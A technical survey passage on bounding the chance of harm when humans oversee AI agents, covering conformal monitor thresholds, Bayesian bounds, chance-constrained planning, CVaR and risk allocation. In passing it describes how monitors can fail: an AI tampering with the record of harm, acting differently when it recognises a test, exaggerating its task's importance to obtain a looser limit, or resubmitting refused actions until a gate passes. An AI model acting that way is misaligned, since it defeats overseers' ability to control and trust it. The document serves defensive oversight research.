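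Bengio and his co-authors tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. The agent starts with 1,024 equally probable descriptions of the payouts, so a 95% guarantee would require c to be below about 0.005%. When c was close to zero, the rule rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also kept the agent from earning most of the reward. When c was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At large values of c, the rule usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

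### Thresholds set from held-out cases

Conformal prediction needs a score for how dangerous an action looks and past cases with known outcomes, but no theory of how the AI system works. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes the version that limits the false admission rate α. The overseer scores n unsafe actions that were not used to design the score. To keep α at or below ε, the overseer calculates k = ε(n + 1), rounded down, and refuses every new action that scores at or above the k-th lowest of the n scores.

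With 50 unsafe runs and a limit of 10%, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new unsafe run is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. For a limit of 0.1%, the overseer would need at least 999 unsafe runs, because k would be zero with fewer.

The claim that every place is equally likely relies on exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the old cases and the new one does not depend on their order. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, for example. Under this condition the bound holds for any score, although a poor score will usually make the overseer refuse more safe actions. The bound can fail badly when the cases are not exchangeable. For instance, a monitor that catches 90% of the unsafe runs in a test set may catch only 30% of a different kind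 of unsafe run that turns up later.

The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets the overseer might have collected. With 50 unsafe cases and a limit of 10%, about 43% of calibration sets would produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 10%. To keep that share below 5%, the overseer can let at most one of the 50 cases fall below the threshold, instead of four.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply both methods to language models. A second model scores the output as it appears, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They treat a whole answer or conversation as one case, so their guarantee covers an alarm at any point in it. In their main experiments, which limit false alarms, both methods stayed within their targets on mathematics problems and harmful conversations.

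A limit on false alarms protects the user from needless interruptions but doesn't limit harm. In an appendix, Schirmer and her co-authors instead guarantee a limit on missed detections, which they believe no earlier monitoring tool for language models could do. This also worked on the mathematics problems, though a strict limit caused many false alarms. Calibration can't make up for a weak score. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that even a score that ranks runs well may give no useful alarm at a low false alarm rate.

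Treating a whole run as one case also gives a simple guarantee over the full horizon. In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) study a robot that has to avoid obstacles but receives only noisy readings of its position. A program uses these readings to estimate the robot's position and velocity. They record 500 runs in which the true state is available and note the largest estimation error in each. The 476th smallest of these errors is 0.0742. If a new run is exchangeable with the 500, there is at least a 95% probability that its largest error at the sampled moments will stay within that value.

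They then enlarge every obstacle by this margin, plus an allowance for how much the error can grow between samples, and have the controller keep the estimated position outside the enlarged obstacles. As long as the error stays within the margin, the true position stays outside the real obstacles. The robot is therefore safe for the whole five seconds with at least 95% probability, without any need to multiply or add up the risks of individual steps. The proof also assumes known limits on the disturbances and on how fast the error can grow.

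This 95% guarantee is an average over runs and may not hold for a particular starting position or after a particular history. It also depends on knowing the true state during calibration. Roboticists can measure a robot's position in a laboratory, but nobody has a comparable way to measure a language model's aims.

### Systems that react to their monitor

A monitor that can block or correct actions changes what the system does next, even if the system isn't trying to evade it. Jahanshahi and Chen's safety filter alters the robot's path, which could alter the estimation errors on which they based the margin. They therefore record the calibration runs with the filter switched on, recalculate the margin and repeat until it settles. (In their example the errors don't depend on the control input, so the repetition makes no difference.)

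ProbGuard learns its model from recordings made before deployment and doesn't update it afterwards. This hardly matters when ProbGuard stops the agent. But when it adds a warning to the prompt instead, the agent continues from a situation that isn't in the recordings, and the model's predictions may no longer apply. At the 90% threshold, agents that received warnings ended 14.07% of household tasks unsafely, compared with 2.60% for agents that ProbGuard stopped.

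*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) considers an opponent that deliberately exploits the overseer's belief. A self-driving car meets a person who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and infers which from how they move. The car's safety filter ignores any possibility the car considers sufficiently improbable, so that the car doesn't have to prepare for everything at once. Hu trained the simulated person to cause accidents, and the person learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief close to uniform.

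In 20,000 simulated encounters, the car collided or left the road 438 times. Hu uses this count to certify a safety rate of 97.34%, with 99.999% confidence. In 475 of the encounters, the person did something the car had ruled out, and 338 of those (71%) ended in failure, compared with 0.5% of the rest. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the car's inference would hold, and certified the filter only for situations that passed. The classifier rejects about 4.7% of situations. Another 20,000 encounters, drawn from the remaining situations, produced 107 failures, which raises the certified rate to 99.21%. Wrong inferences still accounted for 101 of these failures.

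An AI overseer could copy this approach by refusing to rely on its belief when that belief tends to be wrong. But Hu's guarantee assumes that the filter doesn't change the distribution of encounters, and it covers only the one opponent in the simulations. Hu argues plausibly that less aggressive opponents should cause no more failures, but an opponent that later found a better strategy would fall outside the guarantee. So would an AI system that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

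The Bayesian bound holds up better in principle. Its general version lets each observation depend on everything that came before, including the overseer's decisions, so one of the theories can describe a system that reacts to them. That theory still needs a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues discuss an AI that tampers with the record of harm. Under one theory, the record shows whether harm has occurred, while under a rival theory it shows only what someone recorded. Both make the same predictions until the first act of tampering, so no amount of untampered data can favour the first theory. With a small enough c, both will probably stay in the plausible set, and if tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the overseer can refuse the first attempt at tampering. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the approximations that a real system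 would have to use.

So with each method, the overseer has to anticipate the agent's reaction. In the running example, they could widen the range for the detection rate until it includes 30%, assign a positive prior to the theory that the rate is 30%, or calibrate on runs in which the agent already evades the monitor. With the first option, they would report a risk of 0.74% after every clean reading.

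An overseer who can't anticipate the reaction can still look for signs that a guarantee has lapsed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an alarm that compares the average loss since deployment with the loss on the original data, allowing for sampling error in both. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), a method for agents that use search and other tools, keeps a running score that grows when the measured risk exceeds its target. As long as the risk stays acceptable, the score doesn't rise on average, so by the same argument as for W above, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%.

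In the running example, such a score could be multiplied by 7 after each harmful run and by 0.994 after every other run. If the detection rate has fallen to 30%, this alarm takes about 500 runs on average to go off, compared with 8,900 when the overseer watches only the flags. However, three or four runs will have caused harm by then, and the alarm works only if someone recognised that harm.

### Evaluators who misjudge what they see

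People often have to decide which past runs were unsafe, and their mistakes carry over into the guarantee. Suppose evaluators recognise only half of the unsafe runs, and the monitor catches 90% of those but only 30% of the unsafe runs they miss. Of 10,000 runs, the monitor would clear 9,445. The evaluators would find 5 unsafe runs among these and report a 0.053% risk that a cleared run is unsafe. They would overlook another 35, so the true risk would be 0.42%, eight times as high.

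If developers also train the AI system on these judgements, the system may learn behaviour that only looks good to the evaluators. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback.

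Lang and Forré propose to credit the feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. They describe a run by its features, such as "finished the task" or "deleted a needed file". Let x be the actual strength of a feature in the run, y the strength that the evaluator believes it has after seeing the observation, and R the value that the evaluator places on it. Then, adding up over all features:

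- the true value of the run is Σ xR;
- the evaluator's rating is Σ yR.

Suppose an agent finishes its task but deletes a needed file on the way, and the evaluator values finishing at +1 and the deletion at −5. The true value of the run is −4. If the log doesn't show the deletion, the evaluator will rate the run +1, and ordinary training would reward the agent for it. From this rating, someone who knows what the evaluator believed can conclude only that finishing is worth +1. If the same evaluator also sees a log that shows a deletion and no finished task, and rates it −5, both values are known. The first run then gets its correct value of −4, even though the evaluator never noticed the deletion in it.

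Without the second log, any value for the deletion would fit the ratings. Lang and Forré call this uncertainty the ambiguity and show exactly when it disappears. A sufficient condition is that the actual features of every possible run can be written as a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes a run has after various observations. The ambiguity can therefore disappear even if evaluators misjudge many runs, as long as their beliefs across all observations are varied enough.

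The method assumes the developer knows the features and what the evaluator believes after each observation. Lang and Forré accept this is unrealistic. They prove that a more flexible model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows and has no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but they have not tested the idea. If the belief model is wrong, training on the corrected ratings will still reward behaviour that evaluators misread in ways the model leaves out.

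## Limiting the chance of harm when decisions depend on beliefs

Suppose the overseer's belief is right and they will accept at most a 0.5% chance of harm per run. In the running example they can let the agent run unmonitored, run it behind the monitor and refuse flagged runs, or refuse every run. If every approved unsafe run causes harm, the options compare as follows:

| Policy | Chance of harm | Runs completed safely |
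|---|---|---|
| Run unmonitored | 1% | 99% |
| Run behind the monitor | 0.1% | 94.05% |
| Refuse every run | 0% | 0% |

The monitored policy gets the most work done within the limit on the chance of harm. An overseer who only minimised risk would refuse everything. In *Dynamic execution of temporal plans with sensing actions and bounded risk*, Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana proposes chance constraints to avoid such conservatism while keeping a system safe with high probability.

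### Limits and penalties

A chance-constrained POMDP is a POMDP with a set of violations and a limit ε on the probability of ever committing one. This probability, measured from the initial belief to the end of the horizon, is the policy's execution risk. The planner maximizes expected total reward among policies whose execution risk is at most ε. Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019), in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, define a violation as entering a risky state. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, define it as a combination of state and action. The second definition suits the running example better because an unsafe run does no harm until the overseer approves it.

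The overseer could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, without setting a limit. Khonji and colleagues warn that the resulting policies depend too much on the size of the penalty and can be far too risky or far too cautious. In the example, suppose each safely completed run is worth 1. The best policy is to run unmonitored if the penalty is below 5.5 and to refuse everything if it is above about 940. Any penalty in between leads to the monitored policy, so the choice doesn't need to be very precise here. But an overseer who set the penalty at 5 would run unmonitored and accept a 1% risk, perhaps without realising it. Penalties make sense for an overseer who can weigh harm against reward, but one who has promised to keep the chance of harm below a particular level needs the limit.

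### Adding up execution risk

Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived execution risk systematically for problems with hidden states. Let r(b) be the probability, under belief b, of a violation at the current step. A policy can fail now, or it can survive the current step and fail later. Its execution risk is therefore

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σₒ Pr(o | no violation so far) × er(bₒ)

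Here bₒ is the belief after observation o, conditioned on no violation so far. At the last step, er(b) = r(b) because there are no later steps, and planners work backwards from there. The formula is the law of total probability, so it is exact if the model is.

*Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs with Durative Actions* (Khonji and Khalifa, 2023) gives a simple example without hidden states. A robot takes a short route past a fire and has a 10% chance of slipping into it at each of two points, so its execution risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The route therefore meets a 20% risk limit but not a 10% one. With 5.5 seconds available, the short route has an average reward of 81, compared with 9 for a slower route that avoids the fire.

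The two slips are unrelated, so surviving the first doesn't change the chance of the second. When the state is hidden, surviving a step makes it less likely that the run is unsafe. Suppose an unmonitored run has two steps and a 1% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe run has a 50% chance of causing harm at each step. The risk at the first step is 1% × 50% = 0.5%. Among runs that survive it, 0.5025% are unsafe, so the risk at the second step is 0.251%. The formula gives 0.5% + 99.5% × 0.251% = 0.75%, which is correct, since an unsafe run has a 75% chance of causing harm at least once. A planner that didn't condition on survival would use 1% again for the second step and get a total of almost exactly 1%.

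The overseer can do this calculation without knowing whether harm has occurred. If harm goes unnoticed and the run continues, their actual belief in "unsafe" at the second step is still 1%, and they should use that belief to calculate expected rewards. The planner therefore has to keep two sets of beliefs. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that it also has to use different probabilities for future observations in the reward and in the constraint, which complicates the algorithms considerably.

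*ConstrainedZero* trains a neural network to estimate failure probabilities in problems too large for exact calculation. It combines the immediate risk p and the later risk p′ as p + (1 − p)p′, a formula it derives by assuming that present and future failures are independent. That assumption is doubtful for an AI agent whose aims persist through a run. If 1% of runs are unsafe and an unsafe run causes harm at every one of ten steps, the true risk is 1%, but treating the steps as independent gives a overly cautious 9.6%. The assumption can also underestimate risk. If an attacker is certain to strike exactly once, at a random step out of ten, the true risk is 100%, but treating the steps as independent gives 65%.

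### Limits on the expected number of violations

Older work on constrained POMDPs limits an expected total cost. If each violation has a cost of 1, this total is the expected number of violations, which can be very different from the chance of at least one violation. In the ten-step run above, that chance is 1%, but the expected number is 10 × 1% = 0.1. The run therefore meets a 1% limit on the chance of violation, even though its expected number of violations is ten times a limit of 0.01.

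The expected number of violations in a run is never smaller than the chance of at least one, because every run with a violation adds one or more to the count. A limit on the expected number is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on the chance. Which limit an overseer should use depends on the harm. If an agent leaks customer records one at a time, each leak adds to the damage, but a limit on the chance doesn't count leaks after the first. If the harm can happen only once, such as destroying the only copy of a database, the two limits are equivalent.

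The two limits coincide if the first violation ends the run. Ayton and Williams (2018) make this assumption in *Vulcan*, where the mission ends when the vehicle is lost. If the run can continue after a violation, the planner can record in the state whether one has occurred and count only the first. Khonji and colleagues give a more general conversion that treats whole histories as states, so that any method for expected costs can also handle chance constraints.

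Some overseers may want to tolerate a few small violations but not many. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies rules that require the total violation in a run to stay within a set limit with a given probability. The policy then needs more information than the current state, because whether another small violation is acceptable depends on how many came before.

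Keeping to a cost limit reduces reward more when the planner can't see the state. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares planners on a grid with unsafe cells and a limit of about 0.692 on expected cost. With full observation, the best policy earns 4.162. With noisy observations, a near-optimal policy earns 3.426, or 18% less, at about the same expected cost. It tends to move towards the edge of the grid when it is in certain unsafe cells, instead of taking the central corridor. Without the limit, the planner with noisy observations would earn 3.898, but its expected cost would be 1.302.

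### At the start or after every observation

An overseer can apply the limit only to the initial belief or also to every later belief. Khonji and Khalifa's definition allows for both. If the overseer in the running example takes two independent readings, the choice makes a large difference. Approving every run with at most one flag keeps the initial risk at 0.19%, within the 0.5% limit, and completes 98.8% of runs safely. But a run with exactly one flag has a 1.9% chance of being unsafe, nearly four times the limit. If the limit also applies after the readings, the overseer has to refuse those runs and completes only 89.3% of runs safely.

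Applying the limit to later beliefs partly answers Zhitnikov and Indelman's objection that chance constraints average over observations. It also seems better for an operator who has to approve individual runs, because after an accident the operator could hardly defend approving a flagged run by saying that flags are rare.

The stricter version can leave the overseer with no permissible action. If the agent has already started a command that has a 2% chance of doing harm whether or not anyone interrupts it, no policy from that point on can meet a 0.5% limit. Even when the limit applies only at the start, the most rewarding actions may use up all the permitted risk before the horizon ends. In such cases, Khonji and colleagues let a plan end early with a safe manoeuvre, such as an underwater glider floating to the surface for collection. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to refuse further actions,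 provided that stopping halfway is safe.

*ConstrainedZero* instead adjusts its risk threshold during the search. It raises the threshold whenever the risk of an action it examines exceeds the current value and lowers it otherwise, though never below the original target. This lets the planner continue planning when the target is too strict, but the target is then no longer a guarantee.

### The RAO\* search

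Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana and his co-authors introduced the RAO\* algorithm with their derivation. It searches a tree of beliefs. Each action leads from a belief to several new ones, one for each possible observation. A policy has to pick one action at every belief it might reach, so its risk depends on all the branches together.

*Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a search that starts at the initial belief and adds branches step by step. One heuristic estimates the reward still to come and steers the search towards promising branches. Another estimates the risk still to come, and the search discards branches that are too dangerous. Both estimates are optimistic, so the first never understates the achievable reward and the second never overstates the risk that the policy must still take. If the estimated risk of a branch is over the limit, every continuation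 of that branch is therefore over the limit too. After each expansion, the algorithm recomputes the best policy for the part of the tree it has explored.

In the running example, the search starts with a 1% belief in "unsafe". Running unmonitored therefore has a 1% risk, which exceeds the limit, so the search discards that option. Reading the monitor changes the belief to 15.4% after a flag or 0.106% after a clean reading. Flags occur in 5.85% of runs, so approving flagged runs would add 5.85% × 15.4% = 0.9% to the overall risk, which exceeds the limit even if the overseer refuses every other run. Approving clean runs adds 0.1%, which is within the limit, so the search ends with the monitored policy, which approves only clean runs.

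Zhitnikov and Indelman stress that discarding branches in this way does not guarantee that the remaining ones are acceptable. With a limit of 0.5%, two branches that contribute 0.3% each would both pass the test but together exceed the limit. The algorithm therefore still has to check the risk of the complete policy.

If the search runs to completion, it finds the best deterministic policy (one that never chooses at random) for a finite horizon. Its developers demonstrated it on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science agents. Its speed depends on the heuristics, and Ayton and Williams note that good ones are hard to design for an unfamiliar environment. In the worst case, the search goes through every possible policy.

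### Stopping the search early

An overseer who must decide within seconds may have to stop the search before it finishes. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) shows that the resulting policy can break the limit, even when no state is hidden. In the paper's counterexample, the chance of ending with a loss must be at most 2/3. The world moves from the start to state t or state u with equal probability. In t, the planner can take a safe action that gives a reward of 10, or gamble with equal chances of winning 10,000 and losing 100. In u, every action loses 50.

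Suppose the search has explored t but not u when time runs out. A simple optimistic heuristic sets the risk from u to zero. The gamble appears to have a total risk of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is within the limit, so the algorithm chooses it. But u always ends in a loss, which adds another 1/2 and makes the true risk 3/4. Only the safe action, with a total risk of 1/2, would have met the limit.

An optimistic estimate of risk can safely rule out branches, but it can't show that an unfinished policy is safe. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that keeps an upper bound on the risk. The bound starts at 1 and falls only as simulations find paths that end well. In the example, u would count as a certain loss until the search had explored it, so the gamble would have a bound of 3/4 and the algorithm would reject it. An overseer's planner could likewise treat any situation it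 has not examined as harmful, such as an agent's response to an unexpected error message. With little time to search, the planner would refuse more often, but for a safety check, wrongly refusing is better than wrongly approving.

Ayton and Williams avoid the problem differently, for systems without hidden states. Their algorithm, Vulcan, tests each history separately against a condition strict enough that any policy made up of passing histories meets the overall limit. It found a policy for a problem with about 3.5 × 10¹³ states in three minutes, and on smaller problems its policies were on average a few percent worse than the best. If the search is stopped early, the policy may satisfy the limit only up to a shorter horizon on branches the algorithm has barely explored, though most of these are improbable. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*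 (2024) still considered existing planners that can be interrupted at any time inadequate for safe autonomy.

### Choosing at random

In the same counterexample, a planner that can randomize does far better than any deterministic one. If it gambles in t with probability 2/3, the total risk is 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 2/3, exactly the limit. Its average payoff in t is about 3,300, compared with 10 for the safe action. Raising the 10,000 prize would widen this gap without bound.

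Randomising can help because a deterministic policy often can't use all the risk it is allowed. The monitored policy in the running example has a risk of 0.1% under a limit of 0.5%, and the next riskier deterministic policy, which approves every flagged run, has a risk of 1%. By approving four out of nine flagged runs at random, the overseer could reach exactly 0.5% and raise the share of safely completed runs from 94.05% to 96.25%. With a limit of 0.05%, a deterministic overseer with this monitor would have to refuse every run, while a randomising one could let half of all runs go ahead with the monitor in place and complete 47% safely.

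Many authors in this field still prefer deterministic policies. Ayton and Williams cite arguments that randomised policies are hard to carry out reliably, especially with several agents, and add that deterministic ones are easier to interpret and repeat. Khonji and colleagues doubt that users trust random choices in safety-critical decisions. Another objection in oversight is that a flagged run the overseer approves at random is still 15.4% likely to be unsafe, so randomising helps only if the limit applies to the average over all runs.

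### The cost of exact solutions

Deterministic policies are also harder to compute. When the state is visible, a planner can find the best randomised policy under an expected-cost limit in polynomial time. Finding the best deterministic one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Khonji and colleagues prove that chance-constrained planning is hard even with full observation and just two steps. They show that it contains the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. In the planning version, the first step leads to one of many situations, and the planner chooses which ones to continue from. Each choice to continue adds value and some risk, and the total risk must stay within a set limit. An overseer choosing which kinds of flagged run to approve faces the same problem.

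They also give an approximate method that keeps strictly to the risk limit and loses at most a chosen fraction of the best reward. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of possible histories, which itself grows exponentially with the horizon. With three actions and two observations, there are 21 histories for two steps and about 36 million for ten. Khonji and Khalifa's later method translates the problem into integer programming, for which mature software exists, and solves it piece by piece. It outperformed the leading chance-constrained solver for fixed horizons, but its policies are still trees of histories. For an AI agent that takes hundreds of actions in a run, an overseer will have to simplify the model or plan only a few steps ahead. If the overseer plans only a few steps ahead, the risk limit covers only those steps unless there is also a bound on later risk.

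### How bad a violation is

A chance constraint limits only the probability of harm, so it treats two agents that each cause harm in 0.1% of runs the same, even if one deletes a $100 scratch file and the other a $1 million database. An overseer could define only the larger loss as a violation, but then the constraint would not limit the smaller one, and it would still treat a $1 million loss the same as a $100 million loss.

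Average value at risk, also called conditional value at risk, takes severity into account. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, use it to plan the movements of robots. Let Z be the loss and q a small probability. The value at risk is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with a probability of at most q. With q = 0.5%, it is zero for both agents, because 99.9% of their runs cause no loss. The average value at risk is, roughly, the average loss in the worst fraction q of runs, or exactly

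AV@R(Z) = the minimum over t of: t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / q

For both agents the minimum is at t = 0, where the average value at risk is the expected loss divided by 0.5%, or $20 for the first agent and $200,000 for the second. Under a limit of $1,000, the first agent passes and the second fails. The overseer also keeps the chance constraint, since an average value at risk of at most $1,000 implies that the loss exceeds $1,000 in at most 0.5% of runs.

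A limit on the expected loss would also separate these two agents, but it can't separate rare disasters from constant small costs. An agent that wastes $10 in every run has the same expected loss as one that destroys the database once in 100,000 runs, but the average value at risk is $10 for the first agent and $2,000 for the second.

Lew and colleagues limit the average value at risk (CVaR) of the worst moment in each trajectory, so their constraint covers the whole horizon. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies the same measure to problems with hidden states, but to the cost of each step given the current belief.

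Ayton and Williams let the permitted risk rise with the expected reward, on the grounds that people will accept more danger for a more valuable mission. With an AI agent, the overseer would need its own estimate of that value, since the agent could otherwise obtain a looser limit by exaggerating the importance of its task.

Average value at risk has a weakness, because it depends on the rarest and worst outcomes, which the overseer usually knows least about. Lew and colleagues estimate it from simulated trajectories and prove that their solutions approach the optimum as the number of samples grows. But if the agent destroys the database once in 100,000 runs, an overseer who simulated 10,000 runs would have a 90% chance of never seeing it happen. The overseer would then estimate the average value at risk at zero.

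## Dividing a risk budget across steps, failure modes and repeated proposals

To calculate execution risk exactly, an overseer needs a model of how harm at one step is related to harm at another. Often the overseer has only an upper limit on the risk at each step. By Boole's inequality, the sum of these limits is an upper limit on the risk for the whole run, however the steps are related.

### Boole's inequality

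For two events A and B,

Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B)

The last term corrects for double counting, since Pr(A) and Pr(B) both include the cases where both happen. It can't be negative, so dropping it gives Pr(A or B) ≤ Pr(A) + Pr(B). To add a third event, one can treat "A or B" as a single event and repeat the step. For any number of events, the probability that at least one happens is therefore at most the sum of their probabilities.

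For the earlier series of 100 runs with a 0.1% risk each, this gives a limit of 10%. The true figure depends on how the runs are related:

| Relation between the runs | Chance of at least one harmful run |
|---|---|
| At most one run can ever cause harm | up to 10% |
| Each run has a freshly drawn hidden state | 9.5% |
| One hidden state persists, and the first flag stops the system | 0.1% |

In the last case, harm requires that the model is unsafe (1%) and that the monitor misses this at the first reading (10%), because a flag would stop the system before it did anything. The probability of harm is therefore at most 0.1%. Part of the gap between 0.1% and 10% comes from using the same limit for every run. With independent readings, harm in the second run requires that the model is unsafe and passes two readings, which has a probability of 0.01%. For the third run the probability is 0.001%,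 and the sum over all runs is about 0.11%. But if every reading repeats the first, the sum is still 10%, which is a hundred times too high.

If the readings are independent, stopping at the first flag would also stop almost every safe model, because a safe model has only a 0.6% chance of getting through all 100 runs without a false flag.

Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, calculate how much the inequality overstates the risk. It is exact if no two failures can happen together. If ten steps each have a 0.1% risk and fail independently, the true total is 0.996% instead of 1%. If all ten always fail together, the true total is 0.1%. They expect the inequality to be nearly exact in most practical problems, because a vehicle that hits an obstacle at one moment doesn't usually hit another later. An AI agent with a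 persistent harmful aim is less likely to fail only once. The sum would still be a valid upper limit on its risk, but an overseer that keeps the sum within budget might refuse a lot of safe work.

### Unequal shares

An overseer can also use the inequality in reverse, starting with a total risk limit Δ and choosing step limits δ₁, δ₂ and so on that add up to Δ. If the risk at each step stays within its limit, the risk for the whole run stays within Δ. This is called risk allocation, and it works for kinds of failure as well as for steps.

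Ono and colleagues' planner lets the user limit the probability of each kind of failure separately. In one simulated flight, the limits were 10% for missing the runways, 10% for missing a scenic area, and 0.01% for entering a no-fly zone. The planner divides each limit among the time steps of the flight. Its plan had a 0.003% chance of entering a no-fly zone, compared with 37% for a planner that ignored uncertainty, but a 14% higher value of the cost function it minimized. An AI overseer could similarly allow an agent a 5% chance of missing a deadline and a 0.01% chance of leaking customer data.

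The shares don't have to be equal, and equal shares are often wasteful. Suppose an agent buys cloud computing in ten steps, each with its own spending cap, and the overseer accepts a 1% chance that it ever exceeds a cap. The overseer can only estimate what the agent will spend, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation σ is $100. To keep the risk at a step to δ, the estimate must stay below the cap by a margin of

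m(δ) = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds with probability δ. Equal shares of 0.1% require a margin of 3.09 standard deviations, so the agent must plan to stay $309 below every cap.

Suppose the agent needs little money in eight of the steps and as much as possible in the other two. The overseer can reduce the risk allotted to each low-spending step to 0.01%. This raises the required margin there to $372, which makes no difference if the agent plans to spend far less than the limit. The eight low-spending steps then use 0.08% of risk in total, leaving 0.46% for each high-spending step. The margin at those two steps falls to 2.60 standard deviations, or $260, so the agent can plan to spend $49 more at each, and the total risk is still at most 1%. Reallocating the remaining 0.08% as well would gain only another $3 at each.

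### Iterative risk allocation

In the example it is obvious which steps are tight. In general that depends on the plan, and the best plan depends on how the overseer has divided the risk. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems with Constraints on Probability of Failure*, compare the problem to that of a racing driver. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver saves the risk for the corners. Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, finds such a division by trial:

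1. Give every step an equal share of the budget.
2. Calculate the margin that each share requires and find the best plan that respects all the margins.
3. Find the steps where the plan stays clear of its margin. The actual risk there is lower than the share, so replace the share with α × (old share) + (1 − α) × (actual risk), where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the false admission rate).
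4. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps where the plan touches its margin.
5. Go back to the second step, and stop when the plan hardly improves.

In the spending example with α = 0.3, if the actual risk at the quiet steps is close to zero, the first pass cuts each quiet share from 0.1% to 0.03% and raises each tight share from 0.1% to 0.38%. The second pass brings them to 0.009% and 0.464%, which is nearly the division chosen by hand.

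A new pass never makes the plan worse. Steps that used less than their share of the risk budget keep at least as much as they used, so the old plan is still allowed, and steps that used their full share are allowed more risk. However, the algorithm can converge to a suboptimal division.

Ono and Williams tested iterative risk allocation on a simulated underwater vehicle that has to stay as close to the seafloor as possible, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it over 20 time steps. An older method, which spreads the risk evenly, produced a plan with less than a 0.001% chance of collision. Iterative risk allocation used much more of the budget, with a 3.7% chance, and cut the vehicle's average planned height by 44%. Some of this gain comes from using Boole's inequality, which bounds the total risk more tightly than the older method does, rather than from dividing the risk unequally.

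The later work by Ono and colleagues gives a fairer comparison. A vehicle had to get around an obstacle with at most a 1% chance of failure, and the obstacle's position changed in each of 100 trials. With equal shares of the risk budget, the average chance of failure was 0.022%, about a fiftieth of the limit. With optimised shares, it was just under 1%, and the path's objective value, which the planner minimises, was 7–8% lower. Optimising the shares lowered this value in every trial, but computing took 25 to 55 seconds on average, compared with 0.4 seconds for equal shares.

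Optimising the shares removes the unplanned safety margin that equal shares leave. If every failure were twice as likely as the model assumed, the plans with equal shares would still have had a risk of about 0.04%, while the optimised plans would have had a risk of about 1.9%, nearly double the limit. An overseer who isn't sure of the error rates should therefore be wary of optimising the shares, or should lower the total risk budget first.

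### Changing the shares during a run

Computing time matters if the overseer wants to revise the shares during a run. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) present a controller that, at every control step, divides the risk over the next ten steps and picks one of 125 rules for correcting disturbances. Optimising both together is normally intractable, so they replace part of the margin formula with a slightly cautious approximation that standard software can handle. The fastest version takes about 0.3 seconds per step on average, with or without an obstacle. They don't compare it with equal shares or show that the controller will always find an acceptable plan at the next step.

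Each recalculation also starts with a full budget of 15% for the next ten steps, so 15% isn't a limit on the risk of the whole journey. To set such a limit, an overseer has to subtract each step's share from one total budget and give later steps only what remains. The overseer can base later shares on observations so far, as long as each share limits that step's risk given the history up to that point. The total risk is then at most the expected sum of the shares, which never exceeds the budget.

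### When the agent can try again

A step is easy to count if the agent proposes one action and the overseer approves or refuses it. But AI agents often respond to a refusal by proposing something else, and many systems generate several candidates and carry out the first that passes. Wan and colleagues show how multiple proposals affect a gate with a false admission rate of 5% per proposal.

In one example, every action the agent could propose is unsafe, and the gate checks each one using a separate noisy reading. Each check has a 5% chance of wrongly approving the action. If the agent keeps trying, even without intending harm, the chance that the gate approves something unsafe within k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty.

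Those figures assume that the errors are independent. If the gate makes the same error on every proposal, the chance stays at 5%. Without any assumption about how the errors are related, Boole's inequality gives an upper bound of 5% × k, which reaches 50% at ten attempts and 100% at twenty, where it becomes useless.

The monitor in the running example misses 10% of unsafe runs. Suppose the agent could resubmit a flagged run until it passed, and the overseer judged each attempt as if the earlier refusals had never happened. If the readings were independent, an unsafe run would have a 65% chance of getting through within ten attempts. After nine flags and one clean reading, an overseer who had updated their belief on every reading would be practically certain that the run was unsafe.

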